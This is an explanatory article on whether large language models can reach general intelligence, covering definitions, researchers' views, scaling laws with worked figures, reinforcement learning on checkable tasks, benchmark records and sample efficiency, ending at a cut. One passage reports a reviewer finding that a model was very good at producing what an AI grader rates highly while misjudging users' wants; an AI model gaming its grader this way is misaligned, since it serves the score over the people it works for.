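# Language models as a route to artificial general intelligence, and superintelligence as an engineering target

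## What the terms mean and where researchers disagree

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), which developers train to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans, or groups of human experts, across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have not settled whether language models lead to AGI or whether anyone can build superintelligence on purpose, and the people who build the largest models disagree about both questions.

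### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that might come next. The developers already know which token did come next, because they took the text from the web, from books or from code, and so they can score the network. The usual score is a loss:

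loss = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that actually followed and p is the probability the network gave it. If the network gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Pre-training, the first and broadest stage, repeats this batch by batch over trillions of tokens. To produce text afterwards, software picks a token according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

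The formula has no explicit term for facts or reasoning, but a network that predicts the last line of a worked physics problem much better than chance probably contains something that does part of the physics. This is why researchers came to take such a simple objective seriously as a route to general ability. The network's knowledge is spread across its weights. AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, compares this to reconstructive memory, in which the model rebuilds information when it is needed instead of retrieving it from a fixed store. The rebuilt information can be wrong even when it reads well.

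After pre-training alone, a network continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, partly on example answers and partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task and the training program adjusts the weights according to a score. The score may come from people who judge the answers or from an automatic check, such as the known solution to a maths problem or a set of tests for a piece of code. Models trained against automatic checks tend to produce long written working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before the answer. RL also changes what counts as the right output, from the text a person wrote next to any output that scores well, even if no person has ever written it.

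In ordinary use, the weights of a finished model stay fixed. During a task, the model has only those weights and its context window, the tokens it can process at one time. A scaffold, or harness, is software around the model that partly compensates for these limits. If a user wants a bug fixed, for example, the scaffold puts the bug report and a list of available tools into the context window, and the model outputs a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the command and appends the error message, the model outputs a change to the code, and the loop repeats until the tests pass or it reaches the step limit. Other scaffolds search the web, keep notes between sessions or run many copies of the model at once. A model that works towards a goal over many steps in such a loop is called an agent.

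### Where people set the bar

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses AGI mainly to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and until recently ran Google DeepMind, has a stricter definition. He told Kantrowitz (2026) in a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI should have every cognitive capability that humans have, including the ability to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He added that it should also be able to control a body. A system could do most paid office work and still fall far short of his standard.

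The line between AGI and superintelligence depends on how the terms are defined. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a machine with Einstein's creativity across the board would already qualify. Hassabis disagreed, since individual humans have done such things with ordinary human brains. As examples of superintelligence, he gave thinking in 14 dimensions and plugging weather satellites into one's head. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that AGI was under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree the field had already gone past it, to which Hassabis replied "absolutely not".

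Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition used. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the same definition, estimates shifted by ten to fifteen years depending on how the question was framed.

### Sufficient, one component, or the wrong core

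On the sufficiency view, scaling and further training of language models are enough for AGI. *Position* (2026), which argues against this view, cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. It also cites Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, who wrote in 2022 that scaling data, compute and parameters could yield an agent that can do a large number of tasks and learn others with little extra data. Neither statement quite amounts to the sufficiency view, because the most important parts of AGI are not all of it, and Reed and colleagues were describing a broadly capable agent rather than AGI. *Position* objects that each further step of scaling brings a smaller improvement, and argues that effort should therefore go into agentic systems.

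Hassabis holds the component view, that language models are a useful or necessary part of AGI but other parts are missing. He is sure that large foundation models (big pre-trained networks, including language models) will be a key component of the final system. He told Kantrowitz that the only debate in his mind is whether they are "a key component or the only component". Others who hold this view would add different parts. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who led the AAAI panel, wants to combine the network with explicit reasoning. In *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, she described to Brodsky a system in which a language model generates an answer and a rule-based program checks whether the answer makes logical sense.

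Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, holds the replacement view, that a different kind of system must take the language model's place at the core. Fortune (2025) quotes him ruling out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Hassabis could probably agree with that statement, since it includes the word "just". The two disagree about what belongs at the core, where LeCun would put a system that learns to predict the physical world. Hassabis names LeCun as someone who thinks language models are a dead end, and rejects that idea.

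### What counts as "the LLM"

Part of this dispute is about what "language model" means. On the narrowest reading, it is a network that has learned only by predicting text. The leading systems of 2026 do not fit that definition, because they also take in images and often sound or video, have been trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and come with tools for searching and running code. Someone who says that LLMs will never be enough therefore does not contradict someone who says they are most of the way there, if the first means the text-only network and the second means the product with its tools.

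Even specialists find it hard to say where a language model ends and an added component begins. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with an evolutionary search. The model proposes variants of a program, a separate evaluator scores them, and the best ones seed the next round. Researchers who think language models are sufficient can count AlphaEvolve as a language model with a good scaffold, while those who think components are missing can count the search as one of them. Hassabis is interested in what he calls hybrid systems, such as AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. The term "scaling" is no more precise. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that when he talks of scaling up, "that also involves innovation".

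Suppose that in 2029 a system meets Hassabis's demanding bar. It consists of a large network, pre-trained on text and video and trained further by RL, plus a procedure that updates the weights each night using that day's experience. Looking at the same machine, one camp would say that a language model got there through further training, and the other would say that somebody had supplied the missing part, lasting learning.

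What remains after the words are sorted out is a factual question: does the overnight procedure come out of known methods and more computing power, or does it need an idea that nobody has yet had? Sarma and colleagues reach a similar verdict on AGI forecasts in general. Definitions account for some of the disagreement, they write, but people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, still come to very different conclusions. (Language models drafted most of that review and RAND's researchers checked and revised it, so it is better as a guide to the literature than as a separate expert opinion.)

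### Hassabis's missing parts and his moving date

Hassabis has been fairly specific about what today's systems lack. He gave his fullest account in an April 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, which is preserved as a machine-made transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026).

He names continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended. Today's agents keep the same weights from one run to the next, so they adapt badly to the particular setting where they are used. He thinks this is one reason they can't do whole tasks unaided. DeepMind's AlphaZero programs learned board games from their own play, but in January he said that the technique for changing a general model over time "has not been cracked yet".

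Memory is also on the list. Current systems put everything into the context window, including what is unimportant or wrong, which Hassabis calls brute force. He estimates that a million-token window holds only about 20 minutes of live video. Even with a perfect record of everything, finding the item that matters for the decision at hand would still take work. He contrasts this approach with the brain, which replays important episodes during sleep and integrates them with existing knowledge.

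Another gap is reasoning consistently well over long stretches. Hassabis likes to play chess against Gemini, Google's model, and read its written chain of thought. Sometimes Gemini considers a move, identifies it as a blunder, finds nothing better and plays it anyway. The same systems solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but make elementary arithmetic errors when a question is worded in a certain way. He says one or two tweaks might be enough to fix this. In January he had also called for better long-term planning, which he expected to require a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change.

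A reader might expect someone with such a list to think AGI far off. Hassabis does not. In a magazine profile that Mint carried in October 2026, he expects it within two to three years and says that he is "updating nearer and nearer". Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces his earlier estimates, and together with the interviews they give this sequence:

| When he spoke | His estimate for AGI | Years implied | Source |
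|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| April 2026 | "2030 or something like this" | about 2030 | StationLM |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or before | Tom's Guide |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 | Mint |

The latest date in Hassabis's range moved about seven years earlier in nine months. A looser definition of AGI does not obviously explain the change, since in October he still spoke of the full cognitive range of the human brain, though the profile's wording leaves out the physical skills he had added in January. His forecast still warrants some caution, because he has spent his career on this goal and is now chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tom's Guide also reports that he admitted using some urgent language to make governments,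 economists and the public take the matter seriously.

The list and the date are consistent. The component view is a claim about what is missing, while a date also requires a guess at how long it will take to find. Hassabis expects a short search, for one or two big ideas at most. In January, if pushed, he leaned towards thinking that such ideas were needed. By April he put the odds at about 50-50 between needing them and getting there through incremental work on existing techniques, which places him on the border between the component view and the sufficiency view. Someone could also consistently believe that scaling is enough and still expect to wait decades for the computing power.

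### The AAAI survey

The most quoted evidence of what researchers generally believe comes from a survey that accompanied the AAAI report of March 2025. According to the report, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The Decoder reported the figure under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and Fortune presented it as support for LeCun.

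Neither reading quite fits the question, which covered all current approaches to AI, not just language models. The question also separates only the sufficiency view from all other views. A respondent who shared Hassabis's opinion in January 2026 that one or two breakthroughs were probably still to come could have answered "unlikely", and so could one who thought language models were useless for reaching AGI. The result is therefore evidence that most respondents doubted sufficiency, but not that they favored replacing language models over adding components to them.

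The results also need to be read with the sample in mind. AAAI addressed the survey to its whole community and received 475 responses. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) calls the respondents AI researchers, but about a fifth were students. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, so the people who train the largest models were probably a small minority. Of the respondents, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

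Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, and the chapter on embodied AI warns that this choice introduces bias. If a share in that range answered the AGI questions, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who picked the subject themselves, so I would not rely much on its second digit.

The larger problem is that the 2025 figure on whether current methods will scale to AGI predates most of the relevant evidence. The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models trained by RL were new, and "current approaches" meant the approaches of that time. No respondent had seen the models of 2026. Newer publications do not solve this. The survey that Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, call the most recent large one appeared in a journal in October 2025, but its 2,778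 participants answered in October 2023, before the AAAI panel met, and its headline figures are dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts is more recent, with first results in November 2025, but its stated subject is AI's capabilities, adoption and impact, which is broader than whether current methods will scale to AGI.

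## How far more computing power, data and reinforcement learning can take language models

The sufficiency view starts from the observation that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers make the network larger and train it on more text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss follows power laws in model size, data and computing power, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's depth or width hardly affected the loss within a wide range.

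In its strongest form, the argument for scaling is that predicting text better requires more of the knowledge and reasoning that went into it, and that more computing power and data reliably improve prediction. Where existing text offers too little practice, reinforcement learning lets the model practise on problems itself. Models built this way have repeatedly passed tests that critics expected them to fail, so, on this argument, anyone who thinks a part is missing should be able to name something these models still won't be able to do in two years.

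### The scaling law, with numbers

The best-known form of the law dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next token can't always be predicted from the text before it. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes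 roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so increasing both N and D tenfold takes a hundred times the computing power.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the unrounded constants from comments in the source file of the 2022 paper: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. The example below starts from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions, and multiplies both its parameters and data by ten.

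| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.074 |
| Loss (rounded) | 1.921 | 1.806 |

Increasing computing power a hundredfold lowers the loss by 6%. It halves the avoidable part, the loss above E, from 0.227 to 0.113. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again, so the loss would fall by only about half as much. The formula therefore already accounts for the objection in *Position* that each step of scaling brings a smaller improvement, at least for loss.

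The 6% fall in loss raises the typical probability that the network gives to the correct next token from 14.6% to 16.4%. This gain compounds over a passage, making the actual text about 95,000 times more probable over 100 tokens. The percentage change in loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has improved.

The constants are also less certain than their decimal places make them look. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had no access to the original data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted those runs badly. The program that Hoffmann and colleagues used for the fit had stopped too early. It also gave error margins so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs.

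With Epoch's corrected constants, the same tenfold increase lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.886, a drop of 0.088 instead of 0.115. The original constants give a loss of 1.806 for the larger model, which is below 1.817, the corrected estimate of E, the loss of a perfect predictor.

Newer results are consistent with this. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects the difficulty of estimating these constants with the Rashomon effect in statistics, where quite different models fit the same data about equally well. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised law and compares it with Hoffmann's on runs far outside the fitted range. The two laws had similar errors when fitted to a full grid of runs, but when they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of one such grid, the error of Hoffmann's law was about six times that of the revised law.

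Mistakes of this kind have already wasted computing power. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computing power to use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of this advice to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for every run, which understated how well shorter runs could perform. They recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and beat it on a large range of tests. Models did still improve predictably with scale, but for two years the industry had been training models that were too large for their data.

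### Why lower loss does not say which abilities appear

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with difficult reasoning. A network could lower its loss by getting better at predicting either names and set phrases or the rare tokens on which a proof depends, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

Abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 12% of such tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time completes about 82%. Someone who looks only at completed tasks sees a sudden new ability, even though accuracy on each step improved gradually.

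*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists emergent abilities among the phenomena associated with scaling, along with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task, and grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and notes that researchers therefore check their conclusions on other tests. The scaling law can justify a large training budget, but it can't predict whether the resulting model will be able to run a laboratory.

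### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Text is a limited teacher for hard problems, because a textbook usually prints the finished proof and leaves out the failed attempts. RL supplies the attempts. A simple version of it, close to the one that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, works as follows:

1. Software gives the model a problem and samples several answers, say 16, each with its own chain of thought.
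2. A program grades the answers. Suppose four are right and score 1, and twelve are wrong and score 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each score. The right answers now have +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The program then adjusts the weights so that every token in the right answers becomes more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

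If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the weights do not change. RL of this kind therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which pre-training provides. This helps explain why the method became so productive only after years of scaling. Once a model can solve a problem one time in sixteen, RL can train it to solve that problem reliably, and it can then start to solve slightly harder ones.

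The training also rewards long chains of thought when they lead to correct answers. Models learn to try an approach, notice an error and go back, so they can use extra computing power while answering a question as well as during training.

DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 from the same pre-trained network, so the two models offer a fairly clean comparison. V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. R1, which came out less than a month later with extensive RL on reasoning problems, scores 140, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores do not overlap. Epoch found that the best non-reasoning models improved by six points a year, a pace at which the same gain would have taken about 13 months.

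How far reinforcement learning can improve a model depends on how well developers can grade its attempts. Checking a number or running a test takes little time or computing power and gives a result that is hard to dispute, so developers can grade a vast number of attempts this way. Nobody has an equivalent check for a good diplomatic strategy or a kind letter. Developers can use another language model as the judge, but training then pushes the model towards whatever that judge rates highly. In a November 2026 review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz described this pattern in OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. He found that it solved extremely hard problems, often misjudged what the user wanted, and was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. The review is one blogger's assessment, together with users' reports that he collected, and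 it does not establish the cause.

### The record since 2024

Epoch fixed its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These were some of the leading models:

| Model | Release | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Epoch AI |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Epoch AI |
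| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | Lee |

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Scores for recent models are uncertain by several points either way, so small gaps between them mean little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, written for Epoch, breaks down the latest figure. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Programs can grade much of the work in both fields, so checkable answers alone do not determine which model leads in each.

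In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90%. It says the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing focus on RL. But the first reasoning models came out five months after that date, so RL probably explains much, but not all, of the acceleration.

Newer scores show no slowdown. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about eleven weeks earlier. Only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. This index uses a different scale from Epoch's, so the five-point gain cannot be compared directly with gains on Epoch's index.

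Scores on individual tests have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Its designers wanted puzzles that people could manage and that memorised knowledge would not help solve. The best models solved about 3% of them in May 2025 and over 90% in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to EconoTimes (2026).

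FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI recounted in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release announcement, claims 98%. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 in Tier 4. Early models may have lost credit for some correct solutions because of faulty answer keys. But most of the gain must be real, since 5% of the original set is two or three problems and GPT-6 Astra initially solved 42 of the 43. It later solved the remaining one, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

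### What sceptics predicted

Some claims about what language models could never do were specific enough to test. In January 2022, LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of his own choosing. He said that a model trained on text, however large, would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots answered the question correctly, though a correct answer in words falls well short of a general ability to predict physical events.

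The clearest numerical forecast is in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025), which projects scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and concludes that each tenfold increase in training compute would add only one or two percentage points. Shukla wrote that frontier models had already reached about 90% of the achievable maximum on general benchmarks, and that the next generation would be slightly better but cost far more.

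For the exam itself he may well be right, since no score can exceed 100%. As a forecast of progress in general, it did badly. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about eleven points between December 2025 and September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' figures for GPT-6.2 Sol show the cost of a given level falling steeply. (That is the cost of using a model, and Shukla had the cost of training in mind.)

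His calculation also applies the exponent 0.34 to computing power, when in Hoffmann's formula it belongs to the number of parameters. In the worked example above, the avoidable loss falls with computing power at an exponent of only about 0.15. He treats 90% on the exam as a stand-in for AGI, and his curve reaches this level at about the computing power he assigns to Claude 4.1, a model from 2025. By that measure AGI had practically arrived, which suggests that the exam was a poor measure of it. He did expect further gains from better post-training and from letting models think for longer, and much of the later progress came from these two methods.

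Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue more narrowly, in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, that language models reason with real depth only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where rigorous concepts already exist to build on. They would rather train many small specialist models on explicit structures such as knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them. Recent evidence is mixed. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of scientific research workflows and second on physics reasoning, which extends the list of fields. But physics also has rigorous concepts, so these results don't refute the claim for less orderly fields, where tests are scarce.

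Some arguments that scaling has a limit make no testable prediction. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale, because they are static function approximators that cannot reorganise themselves and so lack genuine understanding. He names no task that would remain out of reach, so the results of 2026 do not refute his claim, and poor results would not have supported it. His point about static networks could be tested, however, because it corresponds to a measurable weakness, the lack of continual learning.

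### When the text runs out

The worked example needed ten times as much text, but the supply of human-written text is limited, and adding parameters can only partly make up for missing data. If the data stay at 1.4 trillion tokens, the term B/D^β stays at 0.142, and even an infinitely large network cannot get below a loss of 1.836 with the original constants. The network with ten times the parameters and ten times the data had a lower loss than that.

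Developers can train on the same text several times, which extends the supply but does not remove the limit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) sets out a version of the law for this case that replaces D with an effective amount of data. Each repetition adds less to that amount than fresh text would. Parameters beyond the number that suits the available text also add less.

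Language models can also be trained on synthetic data, which is text that a model generates. Belova and colleagues warn that when one language model simply writes the training data for the next, this often leads to model collapse, in which quality and variety decline over successive generations, or progress soon reaches a ceiling. They see more promise in data derived from something a program can verify, such as proofs in the formal language Lean.

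RL on checkable problems works in a similar way, since the model produces the attempts and the grader separates good from bad. The shortage of human text therefore matters much less for mathematics and code than it did in 2022, though it still matters for subjects in which only people can judge the answer.

A shortage also seems unlikely to stop progress soon. On 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. This is a subjective estimate about a single company. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

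### Sutskever's hundredfold question

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Pre-training had given companies a low-risk way to invest, because they knew that more data and computing power would produce a better model. He expects a return to research now that the data are running out and the computers are already enormous. He said that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but he does not believe that it would transform everything.

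In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in computing power halves the avoidable loss, but the formula does not show whether that would transform anything. The results of 2026 do not settle it either, because nobody scaled up an unchanged recipe. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and to large bets on pre-training, RL and alignment together. The scores are compatible with Sutskever's claim that scale alone would not be enough, but they are evidence against an imminent slowdown in progress, which his remark could be taken to predict.

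He also has doubts about scaling RL, because he thinks models learn relatively little from each attempt. He had heard that companies now use more computing power for RL than for pre-training. In pre-training, the network receives a correction for every token. In the simple form of RL described above, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a single grade, which applies to all of them, including the useless ones. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits per grade.

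Sutskever proposes making reinforcement learning (RL) more efficient with a value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going. A good value function could let training penalise a hopeless approach after a thousand steps, long before the model reaches a final answer. He expects this to save computing power, but thinks developers could reach the same results more slowly without it. The inefficiency of RL therefore means that reaching AGI by scaling current methods would take more computing power, but it doesn't show that scaling is insufficient.

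Sutskever's more serious objection is that a rising benchmark score may partly measure how well the company prepared for the test. Pre-training used all the data available, so developers hardly had to choose. For RL they have to decide which tasks to build, and he suspects that they draw, perhaps unintentionally, on the benchmarks on which they want the next model to do well. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that researchers have found questions from widely used benchmarks in training data. Keeping questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train on thousands of problems of the same type.

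The inference from the benchmark record to AGI has a weak step. The index has risen steadily, but nobody has shown which score would correspond to the full range of human abilities, and benchmarks are easiest to build for the kind of task that RL handles best. Proponents of the sufficiency view can reply that developers will build training tasks for the remaining abilities too, one field after another, and the speed at which scores rose on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath makes this a reasonable expectation. But this approach works only if the list of fields is finite, or if practice in some fields carries over to the rest. Sutskever doubts that it carries over well enough, because he thinks models generalise dramatically worse than people. In the same month that Epoch counted GPT-5.6 Sol among the strongest models ever tested, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark built on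 a complex board game. Its first results suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from their own experience of playing the game.

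## Learning from few examples and continuing to learn after training

A person who plays an unfamiliar board game ten times usually gets better at it and is still better a month later. A language model can also improve over ten games in one session because the earlier games are in its context window, but its weights do not change. When the session ends, it loses what it learned unless the software around it has saved notes.

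Critics say that language models need far more data than people to learn the same thing (poor sample efficiency), that skills they learn in one area carry over badly to others (poor generalisation), and that they do not keep what they learn on the job (no continual learning). A model could have any of these weaknesses without the others. It might learn a company's filing rules from two examples but forget them overnight, or remember everything but need a million examples first. In practice the weaknesses are connected, because a single workplace supplies few examples of anything, so learning on the job requires sample efficiency. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, defines continual learning as sample-efficient learning from experience as it arrives that stays stable over long periods (talk summarised in AI Engineer, 2026).

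### How much text a person needs

Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, defines sample efficiency as the amount of data a learner must see in a field to work in it fluently and competently. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient over the last few years, and thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the data. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, gives a deliberately high estimate of how many words small children hear, based on 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The true figure is probably 10 to 100 times lower.

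| Learner | Words or tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged four | at most 105 million, probably 1 to 10 million | *AI Learning Efficiency* |
| Adult | about 200 million | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Leading models of 2026 | tens to hundreds of trillions | Dwarkesh Podcast |

Chinchilla trained on about 7,000 times as much language as an adult has heard and read. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the ratio is 500,000.

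These ratios don't count what people see. Patel estimates that an hour of video is about a million tokens, so 18 years of waking life would add roughly 100 billion. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens would then have seen about a thousand times as much data as a person. But people born blind also learn to speak and do mathematics, so most of that visual data can't be essential. The ratios also don't account for how much more a model ends up knowing, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Nobody knows how much text a model would need to learn only what one adult knows.

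Larger networks learn more from each token, but the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that size alone won't close the gap. With their constants, an infinitely large network would still need about 270 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, about a fifth of what Chinchilla used. With Epoch's corrected constants, it would need about a seventh. However, the formula describes one way of training, and a different method could have quite different constants.

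### The two programming students

Sutskever considers poor generalisation the most fundamental problem with current models. He told Patel he was puzzled that a model can do very well on hard programming tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first, and it can go back and forth between the two.

Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Today's models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem and generate variations on them. Together with training tasks modelled on the benchmarks,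 this could explain why models score so well on tests but make such basic mistakes at work.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives some practical evidence of how far language models fall short of people in carrying skills over to new tasks. After pre-training on practically the whole public web, a model still struggles to write in certain styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably. To improve it, researchers prepare data for one specialist subject at a time and build simulated environments for one narrow set of tasks after another. If models carried skills over as well as people do, much of this work would be unnecessary. Ng still expects the work to bring rapid progress.

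Patel raised the same objection with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, in *We are near the end of the exponential* in February 2026. Amodei answered by comparing RL to pre-training. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on a narrow range of fiction and generalised poorly to other kinds of text. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which trained on a broad collection of web pages. Amodei expects RL to follow the same pattern as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He says that skills learned on tasks that can be checked automatically already carry over substantially to tasks that can't.

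Computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs through the screen, is a useful test of his claim. Amodei recalled that scores on the OSWorld computer-use benchmark rose from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. Patel still finds this slow for a skill with such clear results. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program to repair, but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but not of an election campaign or a new business, where the result takes months to arrive and nobody can rerun the events with one decision changed.

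Models have recently become much better at working out unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the interactive puzzles, far below GPT-6 Astra's later results. The improvement could be because RL has produced a general skill of exploring and testing guesses, as Amodei would expect, or because OpenAI trained its model on many similar games, as Sutskever would suspect.

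### A value function on a long task
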